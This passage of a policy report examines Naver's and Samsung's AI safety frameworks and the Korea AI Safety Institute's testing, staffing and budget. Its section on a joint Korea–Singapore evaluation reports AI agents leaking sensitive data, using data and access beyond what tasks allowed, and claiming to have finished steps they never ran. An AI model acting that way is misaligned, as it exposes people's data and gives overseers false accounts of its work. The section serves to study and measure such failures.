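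| VI. Assign responsibility | Yes: the board decides | Yes: three layers | Partly: names a team, but no final decision-maker |
| VII. Be open about implementation | Partly: describes methods, not model results | Partly: promises regular progress reports | Partly: describes methods, not results |
| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | Partly: universities, users and a public red-teaming event | Partly: outside experts and the Korea AISI | No |

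Naver's 2024 text was a thin but recognisable attempt to meet the commitments it had signed. Its version 2.0 is stronger on organisation but weaker on severe risks. Samsung's framework covers ordinary product safety sensibly, but it does not meet the two central promises, on thresholds and stopping.

### What outside assessors found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) included Naver among twelve companies with frontier safety policies. It mentioned Samsung only in a footnote, with IBM, as having published a "similar" document in response to the Commitments. METR's index of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also lists Samsung's on-device framework separately. But METR does not count Samsung among the six signatories that had published nothing, such as Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

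METR looked for nine common elements and found five in Naver's policy: deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, a schedule for evaluations, accountability, and a plan for updates. It did not find capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, or a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Naver's was the only one of the twelve policies without measures to protect model weights, the files someone would need to steal a model. The December 2025 edition of METR's report lists the same five elements for Naver.

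The research organisation SaferAI was harsher. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Naver scored 10%, ahead of only Cohere at 8%. The median was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. Naver did best on governance, at 18%, and scored 7% each for identifying and analysing risks. Samsung was not among the companies scored.

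These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would still have scored only 54%. The scores are also based on what companies publish rather than what they do, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly. Naver's rank near the bottom is more informative than its 10% score.

Both assessments concern Naver's 2024 framework, while more recent outside scrutiny has covered its services. *네이버 'AI탭', 경영시스템 국제표준 ISO·IEC 42001 획득* (Park, 2026) reported that Naver's AI Tab, a search and agent service, gained certification in November 2026 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Samsung's home appliance business has had the same certification since 2023. The certification is evidence of orderly management, but it does not show whether a model could help build a weapon.

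### Do the promises apply to firms behind the frontier?

The companies could reply that they have broken no promise because they build no frontier models. The Commitments cover only frontier AI, so most of the clauses do not apply to a company without a frontier model.

This is a strong defence for Samsung's on-device AI, because a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to rival the best models in data centres. But Samsung signed a promise to publish a framework on severe risks. It could have explained in under five pages that it had no frontier models and what it would do if that changed.

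Naver's position is less clear. Lee So-Hyun reported in *If You Don't Know, Just Ask* (July 2026) that Naver was concentrating on its own services rather than competing with the largest technology companies on general-purpose models. Its cloud company also failed to advance in the government's contest to build an independent Korean model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), although the judges considered independence as well as performance.

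In its 2024 framework, Naver required no loss-of-control reviews for "hyperscale" models, the category below frontier, and it uses that word for its own language model. It did not say which of its models, if any, counted as frontier, so the three-month reviews may never have applied to anything Naver had built.

But a model can be dangerous without leading the field. In September 2026 the government chose Naver Cloud to build AI models for cybersecurity, with one version specialised in attack and another in defence, Kim (2026) reported in *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정…공격·방어 '투트랙' 개발*. Naver has committed about 4,000 graphics processors to the project, worth some 200 billion won, according to Jang (2026) in *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현*.

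These models may fall outside the Commitments, even if they prove very capable, because they are specialised rather than general-purpose. Under Naver's 2024 matrix, a model built for cyberattacks would count as special purpose, and the rule would be "do not deploy" if Naver judged that it needed strong safeguards. Version 2.0 does not mention cyberattacks or set a limit on what such a model may do.

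## The Korea AI Safety Institute, 2024 to 2026

Naver and Samsung wrote their own safety frameworks and judge their own models. At the Seoul summit, the South Korean government promised a public body that could test models independently, and the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) opened six months later. It has tested dozens of models and has stayed open since the president who founded it left office. But it is small, cannot block a model's release, and has published few of its results.

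### From announcement to opening

In November 2023 Lee Jong-ho promised only to review the idea of an institute. On 22 May 2024, at a press briefing after the ministers' session, he said the government planned to open one at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) (Daum News, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024). ETRI is a state research institute in Daejeon that belongs to MSIT.

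Using an existing body probably helped the government move quickly, since ETRI could lend staff. It also placed the new institute under the ministry that promotes the AI industry, an issue critics later raised.

Officials visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their AI safety institutes. In October MSIT, by then under a new minister, Yoo Sang-im, presented its plan for "a global AI safety hub representing the Asia-Pacific region". The institute would start with about ten people from ETRI and staff on loan from other bodies, and would hire about 20 more people from 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

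The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its director is Kim Myung-joo, previously a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. Asia Business Daily reported that he began with eight people from ETRI and expected to have 18 by January and eventually about 30. The British institute already had about 130.

### What the institute is for

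The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page describes three research divisions. One studies policy, works with foreign institutes and deals with AI risks to national security. Another identifies risks, develops safety frameworks and tests models. The third does more basic research on AI safety.

On opening day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed an agreement to work with the institute on policy, testing and research. They included Naver, KT, Kakao and Seoul National University, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens* reported that the consortium planned to develop and test safety frameworks together and prepare for international rules.

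Kim called the institute "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" from the start, and said it would help Korean AI companies expand abroad. He had already talked to European officials about exempting Korean firms from some EU requirements if they complied with Korean law. On the institute's website, *AISI Leadership* compares its role to that of a sherpa, an experienced guide.

This approach makes companies more willing to cooperate, which matters because the institute cannot compel them to. But it creates a conflict of interest, because an institute that wants Korean companies to succeed abroad has a reason to be lenient when it reports on their models.

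### How it outlasted Yoon

On 3 December 2024, six days after the institute opened, President Yoon declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. Lee Jae-myung, his main political opponent, won the presidential election that June.

The institute kept its director and its place within ETRI. It had also gained a legal basis in the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching Yoon, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. Yoon's opponents held the majority in the Assembly, so the institute did not depend on his party for support.

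Lee's government went ahead with the AI Basic Act. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that in September 2025 MSIT presented draft rules for applying the law, under the slogan of "minimum necessary regulation" and with a grace period before any fines. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

### What the AI Basic Act gives the institute

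Article 12 of the Act is headed "AI Safety Institute" in the English contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). The Act called on the minister to establish, designate or operate an institute to research and analyse AI safety risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The institute had already been open for a month when the Assembly voted, although the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), says the law "establishes" it.

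Other articles impose duties on companies covering transparency, the safety of advanced models and the use of "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that officials described the safety duty for frontier AI as the first of its kind in any country's law. South Korea now has some binding rules in an area where the Seoul summit produced only voluntary promises.

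Article 12 makes the institute harder to abolish but has not made it a regulator. The institute assesses risks and supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its functions. Kim confirmed that the institute does not make release decisions in an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*.

### The international network

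South Korea did not yet have an AI safety institute when the signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent agreed to work towards a network of such institutes. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore already had one each, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

Kim attended the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, a week before the Korean institute opened. The network had ten members, counting the EU as one, and the United States became its chair. South Korea also planned separate agreements with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan, and agreed to study with Japan and Singapore why AI models give different answers to the same question in different languages.

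That research is relevant to the best argument for having a Korean institute, which is that a model can do well on a safety test in English and worse on the same test in Korean. A good score from a foreign institute may therefore not apply to Korean users. Kim also wants other countries to accept Korean results, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market.

The members have since renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. South Korea took part in its joint tests of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led that on cybersecurity.

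### Forty-two models and few results

In May 2026 the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026, an average of between two and three a month. The list included what each model was tested for but not the results, according to Lee Na-yeon of ZDNet Korea, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any of the models was dangerous.

The main exception to this secrecy was Kanana, a model from Kakao. The institute evaluated it with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, and the two presented the work as the country's first AI safety evaluation. The institute has also tested models in the government's contest to build an independent Korean model, and helped assess AI for the National Assembly before its staff began using it.

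People in the industry suggested to Lee Na-yeon that the institute was reluctant to publish because the results would expose the gap between Korean models and those of the largest foreign companies. If they are right, the conflict of interest has affected the institute's willingness to publish.

### The joint report with Singapore

On 15 June 2026 the institute published its first report with detailed figures, on a joint exercise with Singapore. The two institutes had described the exercise in January, in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The exercise tested whether agents would leak sensitive data during ordinary work, when nobody was trying to trick them.

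They gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee and navigating websites. The full report, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026), covers five kinds of failure:

- not recognising that data, such as a password, is sensitive
- sharing data with the wrong audience, such as people outside the company
- breaking a stated policy
- using more data than the task requires
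- going beyond the agent's permitted access.

Each institute ran the same scenarios in its own test environment. A language model then graded each run against criteria written for that task. The two institutes warned that automated and human graders might disagree, since people differ about what a task requires.

None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents often finished a task but looked at information they did not need. Some appeared to recognise a risk but still acted unsafely, and others claimed to have completed a step without running the tool for it.

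*Agents that complete the task can still leak*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, reports results from 660 runs. The best model met on average about 85% of the correctness criteria and 84% of the safety criteria, but only 40% of its runs, and none of the weakest model's, were both fully correct and fully safe.

The gap between 85% and 40% is not very surprising. If an agent has an independent 85% chance of meeting each of a task's six criteria, it will meet all six only about 38% of the time (0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38). The lower figure is more useful for data leaks, because a single disclosure can cause harm.

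The report is a clear improvement on the list of 42 models, but it identifies models only by letters, so a company choosing an agent can learn what to worry about but not which product is safer. Kim told Lee Na-yeon that the institute would publish as much as possible from now on, unless the company concerned refused. That is a large exception, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to refuse. In the United States, by contrast, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a named Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in July 2026 and published its findings.

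### Agreements with three developers

South Korea signed agreements with three leading AI developers in the spring of 2026. The institute itself signed only the one with OpenAI.

| Developer | Date | Korean signatory | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | MSIT | Safety frameworks and testing methods |
| OpenAI | 17 June 2026 | Korea AISI | Methods for testing high-risk uses, and joint tests with the institute's Korean data |
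| Anthropic | 18 June 2026 | MSIT | Attack tests on agents, risks of misuse in Korean, and sharing information on cyber threats |

The difference in signatories may not matter much in practice, because the institute is supposed to do much of the testing under all three agreements. Its access to models before their release matters more. In November, five months after the last agreement, Kim still listed this access among the problems he had to solve. He said that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, and that South Korea would need both diplomacy and new rules to get access. The agreements seem to have started a working relationship without settling whether the institute can test unreleased models.

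### Six evaluators

In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a National Assembly member from the governing Democratic Party, published figures he had obtained from MSIT and the institute. The evaluation team had seven people. One worked on law and standards, which left six to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compared Korea's six safety evaluation staff with 200 people in Britain and 34 in the United States. The comparison is unfair because the British figure covers the whole institute, but over 100 of the British staff are technical, so the gap is still very large. The table uses the figures in Kim Dong-won's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026), most of which came from Lee Jeong-heon's office.

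| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget, in won |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | Not given | 8.9 billion |
| United Kingdom | About 200, over 100 of them technical | Not given | About 121.6 billion |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later about 200 | Over 80 billion |

The Korean institute also had only five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and it rented two of the five servers. Lee Jeong-heon's office argued that these were too few to test the largest models properly. Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent of ETRI, with control over its own budget and hiring.

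Kim did not dispute the numbers when Kim Dong-won called him. He said that Britain led the world in testing and that South Korea was developing its abilities to catch up. In November he argued that the institute could not do every safety test itself and that specialist companies should take on particular fields. He said that testing whether an AI model helps with chemical weapons requires different knowledge from testing whether a chatbot is addictive for teenagers.

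This division of labour is sensible for everyday harms but less convincing for the most dangerous abilities, where the state may be reluctant to share the details with private testers. Kim has separately asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share, cut off from outside networks.

### The budget and the promised safety plan

The following month another Democratic Party member, Lee Ju-hee, criticised the ministry's spending plan for 2027. Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that MSIT had assigned 6.149 trillion of the 9.43 trillion won for AI to performance and infrastructure, and 27.4 billion to safety and trust. The 27.4 billion covers testing, attack exercises, ethics assessments and work against deepfakes, so the institute would receive only part of it.

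That is a ratio of 224 to 1, compared with 36 to 1 in 2024. The ratio exaggerates the neglect somewhat, because computing hardware is expensive and safety testing needs much less of it. Without one 3.85 trillion won project to buy servers, the ratio is still about 84 to 1. In the opinion column *한쪽으로 치우친 과기정통부의 추*, Jeong Jong-oh (2026) also counted spending on protecting AI from hackers, and the combined amount was still only 2.5% of the total.

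MSIT classified no spending as safety in 2023. In the 2027 plan, safety spending grew by about 36%, while spending on performance and infrastructure grew by 116%.

In September, before this criticism, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had written that South Korea could not risk slowing down because it was catching up, not leading. It should accelerate but have brakes that work, he argued, according to Ahn Se-jun of iNews24. Jeong quoted the line about brakes back at him as an example of words without action.

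At the parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the ministry answered that it would announce safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). It had already begun work on a national AI safety plan. Kim Mi-jeong (2026) reported in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* that about 25 officials, company representatives and experts, including some from the institute, would review proposals for a national safety management system, a stronger response to advanced AI and protection in daily life.

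The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December and kept the AI total at 9.4 trillion won. Kim Dong-won's *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (2026) gives no separate figure for safety, so the Assembly may have changed that amount. The ministry had apparently not published the safety plan by 5 December, though it still had most of the month to meet its deadline.
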